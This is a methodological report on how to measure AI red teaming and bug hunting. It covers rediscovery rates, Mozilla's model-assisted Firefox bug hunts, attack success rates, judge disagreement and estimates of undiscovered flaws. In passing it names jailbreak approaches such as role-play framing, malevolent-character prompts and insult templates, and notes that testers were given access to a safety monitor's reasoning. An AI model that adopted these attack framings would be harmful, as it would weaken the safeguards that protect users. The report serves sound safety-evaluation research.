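Many people who each find one bug may still have an advantage over a few who search all year. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow? (2016)*, a paper on bounty programmes, compares bugs to genes expressed only under pressure from a changing environment. A new tester changes the environment by trying things nobody had tried before.

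Suppose, for illustration, that each tester's habits let them find only a random fifth of the bugs. Five employees could then find at most 67% of the bugs, however long they worked, while 20 people could find up to 99%. The gain comes from having more people with different habits, wherever they work. A company could get some of that gain by moving staff between products, and outsiders who all used the same popular tool would add much less.

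### Employees with a new tool

In 2026 Mozilla's employees found far more bugs than usual after they began using Anthropic's models. According to Mozilla's account, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, done with Anthropic, led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which identified 271 vulnerabilities that were fixed in Firefox 150, released in April. For comparison, Atefi and colleagues counted 268 original security reports for Firefox in all of 2021.

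Mozilla fixed 423 security issues that April, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. Its previous monthly record was 76, set in March. Besides the 271, Mozilla found 111 other bugs internally, about a third of them also with Mythos. The remaining 41 presumably came from outsiders. If so, outsiders supplied about 10% of the month's bugs, compared with 30% of the reports in the older data. Their share could have fallen this far even if they found as many bugs as before, because Mozilla found so many more itself.

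Some of the 271 bugs were up to 20 years old. Mozilla's staff had missed them, and so had everyone who could have claimed a bounty for them. Yet The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a post in which Mozilla says it hasn't seen any bugs "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher." If that is right, both employees and outsiders were able to find the bugs but were unlikely to in the time they had. A better method would then have mattered far more than whether the testers worked for Mozilla.

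The count may exaggerate how much safer Firefox became. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that Mozilla's official advisory for Firefox 150 has just over 40 entries and credits only three of them to Claude, so many of the 271 are probably less severe. (A single entry may also cover several bugs.)

This case also doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. Mozilla's developers know Firefox well, and they built a system in which the model writes and runs its own test cases to check each suspected bug. An outside team with the same model might have found fewer bugs or different ones. Few outsiders could have tried, because Anthropic had given the model to only a handful of organisations. Anyone can read Firefox's source code, so the insiders' main advantage in access here was having the model.

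### How often two people find the same bug

The browser records also show how often someone reports a bug that another person has already reported, which Atefi and colleagues call rediscovery. In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of the bugs in released versions and 4.3% of those in development versions. In Firefox, the figures were 9.3% and 12.4%.

These percentages depend heavily on how quickly the company fixes bugs, since a fixed bug can't be found again. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to fix a bug in a released version and 12 days in a development version. People rediscovered development bugs at about three times the daily rate, even though far fewer outsiders were looking. Atefi and colleagues infer that development versions contain more easy-to-find bugs, which people find and remove before release. This is probably right, although rediscoveries cluster in the first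 few days, so a long wait for a fix lowers the daily average.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked mainly at bugs of high or critical severity. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same bug, and they treated Google's own discoveries as coming from one party.

| Software | Period | Bugs in the sample | Found more than once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
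| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |

The true rates are probably higher, because people have little reason to report a bug again once its fix is public, and they don't always record duplicates. Heartbleed, the best-known bug in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so Herr and colleagues couldn't count it as a duplicate.

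Internal discoveries are especially easy to overlook. An outsider reported one Chrome bug on 21 March 2012, and a second outsider reported it a week later. On 4 April a member of Chrome's security team mentioned in a comment that Google had found it too. Without the second outsider's report, Herr and colleagues would have dropped the bug from their count. Anyone who read only the main record would have thought Google had missed it. If this happens in a public database built for tracking bugs, it must happen more often with AI developers, who publish much less.

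The rediscovery rate of about 10% measures the chance that *anyone else* reports a bug before the developers fix it. If 1,000 other people were looking, each with the same independent chance of finding a given bug, that chance would only have to be about one in 10,000 to produce a 10% rate. Even equally skilled people with the same habits would then hardly ever find the same bug, because each finds so few. The low rate therefore doesn't show that testers see very different things.

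### Why RAND's estimate is lower

Some governments care about rediscovery because they keep bugs secret to spy on people, and a secret bug is more dangerous if a rival is likely to find it too. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that others discover and disclose about 5.8% of a stockpile of secret bugs in a year. Herr and colleagues put the annual rediscovery rate for Chrome, Firefox and Android bugs at between 10.8% and 21.9%.

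An earlier error made the gap look larger. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave a range of 15% to 20%, which The Hill reported in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. The researchers had relied on Chrome's "duplicate" labels, some of which marked repeat reports from ClusterFuzz or from the same person. They checked the records by hand and published lower figures for Chrome and Firefox a few months later.

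Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a bug) from a private group they call BUSBY. They measured how often someone publicly disclosed a bug that the group was keeping secret. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties reported the same bug to its developer. People who build exploits for spies choose bugs that are useful for breaking in, and may search by hand where public bug hunters use automated tools. Groups that search differently should find fewer of the same bugs.

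The RAND figure also leaves out rivals who found a bug and kept quiet. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could know the real rate without seeing every bug held by every such group. This is a fair criticism of the wording, which refers to discovery by others in general, and the figure is better read as a minimum.

The figure is also low because it is measured over one-year periods, which matters to anyone measuring overlap between red teams. Ablon and Bogart divided their 14 years of data into one-year periods, calculated the share of the stockpile that became public in each, and took the median. With 30-day periods, the median was zero because nothing became public in most months. Over all 14 years, about 40% of the exploits became public.

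RAND's estimate of how long an exploit lasts suggests a higher annual rate of discovery. The average is 6.9 years, from a model that assumes a constant risk of discovery. That works out at about 13% in the first year, well within the range that Herr and colleagues found. The lifespan estimate covers only 127 of the exploits, so the two RAND figures needn't match exactly, but much of the disagreement between the two studies seems to come from which summary figure is used.

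### Teams that test the same website

Browser records can't show how much two teams' findings would overlap if each could finish its search, because developers keep fixing bugs while people look for them. Usability researchers avoid this problem by giving every team the same website and comparing their reports. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed studies in which several people evaluated the same product, and described an "evaluator effect" in which evaluators tend to report different problems even when they use the same method. Evaluators also disagree about how serious a problem is. In Rolf Molich's Comparative Usability Evaluation studies, including CUE-2 and CUE-4, professional teams separately tested the same website and reported very different lists of problems.

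This setup is much closer to what one would want for AI red teams, because nobody has to stop when someone else reports a problem first, and each team hands over its whole list. An AI developer could do the same by freezing one version of a model and keeping every team's findings sealed until all have finished.

Even teams with no special insight can produce a list in which most problems were reported by only one team, as with the two identical teams earlier. If ten identical teams each have a 5% chance of finding any given problem, about 79% of the problems on their combined list will have been found by only one team. With a 30% chance, that share falls to about 12%.

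Whoever compares the reports also has to decide which findings match. One team might write that customers don't understand the label on a button, and another that customers abandon their purchase on that page. These could be the same problem or two different ones. If two teams report 30 problems each, a strict reader might match three of them and a generous reader 12, so the overlap would be 10% or 40% of each team's list. The strict reader would count 57 distinct problems in total, and the generous reader 48.

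### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Software developers can usually tell whether two reports concern the same bug, because a bug has a location in the code. If one fix stops both failures, the same bug probably caused them. Android's Stagefright bugs, for example, let attackers take over a phone with a media file, and Herr and colleagues treat several of them as separate because the fix for the original bug didn't stop the others.

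Even for software, deciding whether two reports describe the same bug sometimes takes judgement. One Chrome bug had two supposed duplicates from different people, but one turned out to concern a different piece of software, and nobody could reproduce the other.

Telling whether two testers have found the same flaw is much harder with a language model. Suppose one tester gets a forbidden answer by asking for a story and another gets it by asking for a play. There is no faulty line of code to compare. The developer can retrain the model on the first attack and check whether the second still works, but retraining changes much else. If the second attack fails, it may have exploited the same weakness, or the model may now refuse more requests of every kind. The team that found an attack very similar to GPT-Red's "Fake Chain-of-Thought" had no shared bug number to link the two, and they may or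 may not be the same flaw.

Random outputs also make it harder to measure how far AI red teams overlap. Most browser bugs show up again when someone repeats the same steps, though bugs that depend on exact timing may not. If a prompt exposes a language model's flaw one time in five, and one tester finds the flaw with it, a second tester who tries the same prompt once has only a 20% chance of finding it too. Anyone comparing AI red teams should therefore run each team's successful prompts many times before concluding that the teams found different things.

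Shared knowledge can increase overlap in both fields. Herr and colleagues mention that when well-known researchers publish several bugs in one program, others start looking there. AI testers also read the same papers and forums, where FAR.AI got most of its 67 jailbreak techniques. Two teams that report the same jailbreak may therefore have copied it from the same place, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much of the system they have covered.

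## Why the number of reported issues does not measure a red team

A red-teaming exercise can produce a very large number of findings or successful attacks and still miss important flaws, yet developers and event organisers often sum up exercises with that number. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that 324 crowdworkers made on early Anthropic models. Anthropic's staff, who had tested the models only informally, found successful types of attack that don't appear anywhere in the crowd's data, such as asking a model to play a malevolent character. Nobody could have guessed from the totals that the outside testers had missed these attacks.

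### What the count adds up

Number the flaws in a system from 1 to N. Let p₁ be a team's chance of finding flaw 1, p₂ its chance of finding flaw 2, and so on. The number of distinct flaws the team will find on average is

expected count = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

A red team can report few issues because it is bad at finding flaws or because the system has few of them. A team with a 3% chance of finding each of 100 flaws will find three on average, and so will a team with a 30% chance of finding each of ten. These averages hold even if finding one flaw makes it easier to find another. Someone who knows only that a team found three flaws can't tell whether it missed 97 or seven.

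Each of these chances depends on the version of the model and on the team's brief, hours and access. If any of these differ between two teams, the difference in their counts may have nothing to do with skill. Luck also affects the count. If a system has many flaws, each with a small and independent chance of being found, a team that would find 10 on average will find 7 or fewer, or 13 or more, about 43% of the time.

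### Prompts, techniques and flaws

The formula counts each flaw once, but published totals often count prompts or conversations. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers used a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, that template produces 520 prompts, or 104 conversations of five prompts each, but it is one technique and probably exposes one flaw. FAR.AI's 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 were combinations of only 67 techniques.

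Duplicate reports inflate the total by an amount that depends on how a team works. If 40 people who can't see each other's reports each find one of the same ten flaws, they file 40 reports, while ten colleagues who share notes might find the same ten flaws and file ten.

Even a high count of distinct flaws can come from a narrow search. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built an automated attacker to search gpt-oss-20b for six kinds of failure, such as data leaks and misuse of tools. It found 47 flaws, compared with 12 for three human experts who had the same number of queries, though the effort may not have been equal, since a person can run out of time long before running out of queries. When Wei and colleagues dropped the requirement that the search cover every category, the attacker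 still found 44 flaws, but in only two of the six categories.

A report of a rude joke also adds as much to the count as a report of a working attack. If each level of Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is four times as serious as the one below, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 64 low-severity ones.

A severity score that includes factors other than harm can rank a less harmful flaw above a more harmful one. Wei and colleagues call a flaw high-severity if its weighted average is at least 7 out of 10, with potential harm weighted at 40% and breadth, novelty and reproducibility at 20% each. A flaw that scores 3 for harm and 10 for everything else qualifies with 7.2, while one that scores 10 for harm and 4 for everything else gets 6.4 and doesn't qualify. Their 21 high-severity flaws may therefore include some that scored low for harm but high for novelty and reproducibility.

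### Effort, access and pay

A count is more useful if the organisers also record the effort behind it. In the bounty that Cunningham and colleagues describe, participants attacked Anthropic's later classifiers using eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got successful answers to more than five of them. Participants reported how long they spent developing each jailbreak, and Anthropic counted their queries, so it could calculate vulnerabilities per hour or per query.

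Some users may have joined the bounty for reasons other than red teaming, so Anthropic counted queries only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. This filter is reasonable, but it could also exclude a very good attacker whose queries the classifiers rarely refused.

Dividing the number of reported issues by hours worked doesn't correct for differences in access. AISI could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol's safety monitor while attacking the model, so AISI's hourly jailbreak rate isn't comparable with that of a team that saw only refusals.

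Paying per item rewards people for splitting their work into many small findings. Most of Anthropic's crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and Ganguli and colleagues think this encouraged them to reuse templates. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the dataset mostly reflects the habits of those who worked fastest or longest. The $50 payments at DEF CON in 2024 had a similar effect.

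Salaried employees have no reason to split one flaw into several reports, and they may prefer to group flaws together when a launch is close. A bounty programme could therefore produce many more reports than an internal team even if both found the same flaws.

### Who decides that an attack worked

The total also depends on who judges the reports. At DEF CON in 2023, the judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, and a stricter or more lenient panel could have accepted a very different number.

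Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successful the attacks were in 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations, then measured how well the reviewers agreed with each other and with the attackers' ratings of themselves. They used kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attackers' ratings.

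Raters in recent studies have agreed more than those in 2022. Timm and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 between two annotators at FAR.AI, and *JailMeter* (2026) reports 0.86 for three annotators who labelled 100 cases. FAR.AI's annotators probably had an easier task. They judged whether a response was a specific, usable answer to the attacker's request, while the raters in 2022 judged how well someone had made the assistant "say something bad." If outsiders are good at finding harms that nobody has defined yet, judging their reports will be more like the 2022 task.

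High average agreement between graders can also hide disagreement on borderline cases. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares a human annotator with an automated grader that judged each response five times. Where the grader's five verdicts differed, the annotator agreed with its final label 56% of the time, which was no better than chance. When the annotator later relabelled 124 responses, 93% of the labels stayed the same, so the annotator wasn't just guessing.

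Automated judges can even disagree about which of two models is safer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses to one kind of attack, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 3.5% of the attacks on Llama 2 as successful and 7.7% of those on Llama 3, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, gave 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though that difference could be due to chance. The human labels showed almost no difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. (They all came from one person, the lead author.)

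The eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, nearly all of them failed attacks, but split on another 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the human labelled as successes. So even judges who agree on most responses can disagree on most of the successful attacks. Researchers also often don't say what they are asking a judge to decide. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

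### How many tries it takes to find something

Whether a team finds a flaw also depends on how often it repeats a prompt. If a prompt produces a harmful output in 1% of tries, the chance of seeing that output at least once in 100 independent tries is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance per try | Seen in 1 try | Seen in 10 tries | Seen in 100 tries | Seen in 1,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
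| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

If a prompt produces a flawed output 1% of the time, a developer who repeats it ten times to check a tester's report has a 90% chance of not seeing that output, and might wrongly reject the report. The developer would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

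In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much repeating a request can change a result. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and none succeeded on a single try. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the responses were. With a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases, the figure was 100%, but some of the responses it accepted were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

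They also compared two jailbreaking methods on another model, Vicuna. One method, which rewrites the request, could use up to 25 responses, while the other, DeepInception, got only one. The rewriting method scored 32 percentage points higher. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both methods to five responses and cut the rewriting method from five lines of search to one, it scored 50 points lower than DeepInception.

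The probability that a prompt produces the bad output is a better measure than whether a red team found that output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this probability for many prompts. It then uses the growth of the highest values as prompts are added to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many. Such forecasts are needed because a behaviour that occurs once in a million requests will probably not appear in a test of 10,000, but will appear about 1,000 times in a billion.

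Some of the randomness comes from the judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if an automated judge called it harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so that randomness had caused it. But their rule is harsh, because a judge that recognises a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Turning off the randomness makes verdicts more consistent, but the judge may then repeat the same mistakes.

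### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that attack success rates, which divide successes by attempts, often can't support the conclusions people draw from them. The paper treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates how patients in general would do. Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions.

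*Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. For example, comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate would be a poor way to judge the new drug. *Measurement validity* means that each success rate accurately measures the intended probability.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues (2023) made an incoherent comparison when they reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method generated 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the rival method got one response per request. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

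To see how much repetition contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under many settings. For the larger of the two chat models, the success rate for single responses was about 20% under nearly every setting. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

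This happened because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. Suppose 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The single-response rate is 20%, and the same 20 requests succeed no matter how many times each is tried. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but almost all 100 requests will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

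They then took 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' (2024) comparison of 17 jailbreaks and tried each one 50 times at a very high temperature, without a jailbreak. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best jailbreak on the same model. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an elaborate attack may add little beyond repeating the request. Some of the requests were also hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Counting an answer to that request as a successful attack is a validity problem, because the model hasn't done anything wrong.

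The choice of judge mattered less in the part of the experiment where Huang and colleagues had used a separate model to pick the most promising response before the judge saw it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this gave only modestly lower rates than letting the judge assess every response.

But a judge can make two equally safe systems look different, and checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. In one of their examples, half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge recognised 90% of successes and counted 30% of failures as successes on one system, but recognised 76% of successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the other.

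Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will mistake a harmless response for a successful attack. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 100.

### Comparing an internal team with an external one

Published figures from internal and external teams often measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. For prompt injection against GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan reported that attacks succeeded in 8.5% of cases when allowed 15 attempts per case, while OpenAI reported the average success rate of single attempts. Gray Swan's figure would correspond to a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt if every case were equally hard, or 8.5% if attacks always succeeded in some cases and never in others. Narrowing this range would require the results of individual attempts.

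Even if both teams worked under the same conditions, an organiser would have to ask them for the same thing, such as the number of distinct flaws that recur in at least 5% of tries.

For the measurement to be valid, the same people should judge both teams' reports without knowing who wrote them. A developer's employees may accept a colleague's shorthand but reject an outsider's report of something the company has decided to tolerate. If each team found 20 real flaws and the judges wrongly rejected 10% of the insiders' and 30% of the outsiders', the insiders would be credited with 18 flaws and the outsiders with 14. Removing names might not be enough to prevent this, because insiders' use of company jargon could identify them. A third party could recheck a sample of accepted and rejected reports from each team.

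### What counts are good for

Counts are easy to produce and understand. They also give testers something to compete over, and at DEF CON in 2024 small payments for small findings kept at least one excellent tester from giving up. Some exercises also don't need to measure anything. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for red teaming that serves as an "existence proof," where one example is enough to show that a flaw exists.

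Issue counts are most informative as a trend measured under a fixed protocol. Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to models without telling them which model they had, so differences between models probably didn't come from differences between testers. But the protocol didn't settle which measure of success to trust. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger according to an automated harmfulness score, while the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size.

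There is some evidence that rankings hold up better than absolute figures. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten verdicts instead of one, the attacks they tested stayed in the same order. The reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found occurred when they changed the number of tries and the search method, both of which a fixed protocol would hold constant.

A fixed protocol becomes less useful as developers learn from it. If a company trains each new model on last year's findings, the same test will produce fewer findings even if the model has as many other flaws as before.

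### What to report with the count

A few more figures would make a count much easier to interpret. Suppose two teams have tested the same model:

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings filed | 120 | 15 |
| Distinct, validated flaws | 14 | 11 |
| Severity of those flaws | 12 low, 2 medium | 5 low, 3 medium, 3 high |
| Median reproduction rate | 2 in 100 tries | 40 in 100 tries |
| Hours | 900 | 200 |
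| Access | Released product | Filters off |
| Flaws new to the developer | 4 | 7 |

Team A filed eight times as many findings, but Team B found nearly as many flaws, including all the severe ones, in less than a quarter of the time. Team B's access may explain much of this. The developer could check by testing whether Team B's 11 flaws also occur in the released product. If only two do, Team B mostly found flaws that the filters block.

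The number of validated flaws depends on how they are judged, so the report should describe the judging too. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counts as harm, which judge decided and where the cutoff was. They also recommend checking the judge against a small human-labelled sample. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving both sides the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate as testers repeat a request.

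The number of flaws new to the developer is the most direct measure of whether insiders missed something, but it is reliable only if the developer finalized its list of known flaws before the red team began. The developer could publish this number, broken down by severity, without describing the flaws.

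## Estimating the flaws that no team has found

A developer can count the flaws its testers found, but a release decision also depends on how many they missed. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake they can't drain, and several of their methods carry over to red teaming.

### Two lists and their overlap

Biologists can estimate the size of a fish population by capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. In red teaming, the flaws on the first team's list count as marked.

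Suppose team A finds 40 flaws and team B, working separately, finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If A's flaws are neither easier nor harder for B than the rest, B has found about 30% of all the flaws in the system. Its 30 flaws are then 30% of the total:

estimated total = A's flaws × B's flaws / shared flaws = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) notes that software engineers already use this method to estimate how many faults independent inspectors have missed.

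With lists this short, chance can change the estimate considerably. If there really are 100 flaws, the number on both lists will fall between 8 and 16 about 95% of the time, which gives estimates from 150 down to 75. The estimate also depends on who decides which findings match. For the two lists of 30 usability problems discussed earlier, the strict reader's three matches would give an estimate of 300, and the generous reader's 12 would give 75.

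### When both teams find the easy flaws

The bigger problem is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, each of which a team finds with probability 0.9, and 180 hard ones, each of which it finds with probability 0.05. Each team expects to find 18 easy flaws and 9 hard ones, 27 in all. The number they share is about

20 × 0.9² + 180 × 0.05² = 16.2 + 0.45 ≈ 16.7

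and the estimate is 27 × 27 / 16.65, or about 44. The true total is 200. The teams know of about 37 flaws, so they would think they had found 85% of them when they had found 19%. They also share more than 60% of their findings, which could easily look like a sign of thorough testing.

Real testers probably behave somewhat like this. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to steer red teams, notes that testers left to explore freely tend to focus on familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that paying them for easily identified harms makes this worse.

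If p is A's chance of finding a given flaw and q is B's, the estimate will be near

true total × (average p × average q) / (average of p × q)

When the same flaws are easy for both teams to find, the average of p × q is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate is too low. When each team is good at finding the flaws the other tends to miss, the estimate is too high. Developers can cause this second error by assigning one team biology and another hacking to avoid duplicate work. If the two areas don't overlap at all, the teams find no flaws in common, and the formula divides by zero.

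| Teams | A's flaws | B's flaws | Shared | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All flaws equally hard | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 easy flaws and 180 hard ones | 27 | 27 | 16.7 | 44 | 200 |
| Two internal teams, half the flaws easy and half hard | 30 | 30 | 13 | 69 | 100 |
| One internal team and an external one with the opposite strengths | 30 | 30 | 5 | 180 | 100 |

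The last two rows both describe the imaginary system from the start of this report, which has 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones. Replacing the second internal team with an external one raises the estimate from 69 to 180. An estimate from two similar teams is best treated as a rough minimum.

Splitting the flaws into groups and estimating each group separately can help. In the example with 200 flaws, the easy group gives 18 × 18 / 16.2 = 20 and the hard group gives 9 × 9 / 0.45 = 180, which are both correct. But this requires knowing which flaws are hard, and 0.45 is only the average number of hard flaws that both teams find. About 64% of the time they would share none, and then there is no estimate for that group.

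Flaws that neither team could ever find don't affect the estimate. If the system in the first example also had 1,000 flaws that appear only in Khmer, and nobody on either team spoke Khmer, both lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100. Automated testing has the same limit, because a testing tool can't find bugs in code it can't reach (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023, *Reachable Coverage*). So comparing two internal teams' lists can suggest how many flaws those teams have left to find, but not how many flaws insiders could never find.

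### The chance that the next report is new

A developer who has one set of reports instead of two lists can use Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next report concerns a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports.

Suppose testers have filed 60 valid reports, and 30 of them describe flaws that appear in no other report. If we set aside any one report, its flaw will be missing from the other 59 only if the report is one of those 30. Half the reports are in that group, so the next report has about an even chance of describing a new flaw, provided it comes from the same kind of testing.

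The estimate requires keeping duplicate reports. If a bug bounty discards them, every flaw on its list appears exactly once, and the estimate is always 100%. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using such lists.

They recommend that software developers use the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered bug, because it is slightly too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate from 25 reports averaged 29.3%, while the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true chance in 47% of individual samples, so it would often fail as an upper bound for a developer with only one set of 25 reports.

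In a small sample, a single report can also change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. Saudi Arabia comes up eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new answer is 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% built into the example. With one more or one fewer of these answers, the estimate would have been 27% or 13%. The paper's correction pulls estimates towards 50% when single observations dominate, but here it only raises the estimate from 20% to 20.4%.

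Many flaws can remain even when the chance of a new report is low, because the combined chance of finding any of hundreds of rare flaws can still be small. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas see this as an advantage of the measure, because ten bugs in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. That reasoning is sensible for ordinary bugs but less so for security, where an attacker may deliberately search obscure menus for flaws.

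### How many more flaws would further testing find?

A discovery curve shows the number of distinct flaws against the number of reports. It usually flattens as testing goes on, and the Good–Turing estimate is its slope at the end. The Good–Toulmin formula extends the curve. If f₁ is the number of flaws reported once, f₂ the number reported twice and so on, and the new testing is t times as large as the old, then

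expected new flaws = t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Suppose the 60 reports cover 43 flaws, of which 30 were reported once, 9 twice and 4 three times. Another 60 reports (t = 1) should turn up 30 − 9 + 4 = 25 new flaws. A developer could compare that with the cost of the extra testing.

The formula works well up to about a doubling of the testing, then becomes unstable. With four times as much new testing, each flaw with three reports adds 64 to the forecast, and the total comes to 232 new flaws from 240 reports. That can't be right, because it would mean that testers were finding new flaws faster than at the start.

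A curve can also flatten because the testers have run out of ideas. When Mozilla's staff started using a much better model, the number of security fixes in Firefox jumped within a month. A forecast based on earlier reports would have covered only the flaws that the old methods could find.

### Testers who learn as they go

Most work applying these methods to software concerns fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of semi-random inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and the program's behavior on that input, such as the path taken through the code, as the animal's species. The rare species that the fuzzer has found then give information about the species it hasn't.

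This can put an upper limit on the risk even when a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities. An input that exposed a vulnerability would count as a new species, so the chance of exposing one can't be higher than the chance of finding any new species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly little bias and improved as testing continued.

But modern fuzzers keep any input that does something new and try variations on it, so later inputs don't come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Böhme's early results held up reasonably well despite this, but later work has treated it as a more serious problem. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error rises during a campaign, and proposes new estimators to allow for it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues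 write that the resulting bias still prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program a fuzzer can reach.

Human red teamers adapt at least as much. AISI's testers kept improving their jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, so an estimate from their first few hours would have poorly predicted their results on the third day. People also reuse attacks that work. If one tester files 50 more reports of a known flaw, the flaws reported only once account for 30 of 110 reports instead of 30 of 60. The estimated chance of a new flaw drops from 50% to 27%, even though the testers have learned nothing new about the system.

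Developers adapt too, by looking at results as they arrive and stopping the test when the numbers seem good enough. A bound that is right 95% of the time when checked on a date fixed in advance will be wrong more often if the developer checks it every day and stops at the first good figure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

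Li and colleagues tested their method by drawing at random from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which a language model had sorted into 538 kinds of failure. The chance that a session would contain a kind of failure not yet seen started at about 15%. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%. That is a lot of testing for a modest claim, although their bound was tighter than the standard ones they compared it with. They acknowledge that the method ignores severity, so a new way to misname a file counts as much as a new way to delete a database.

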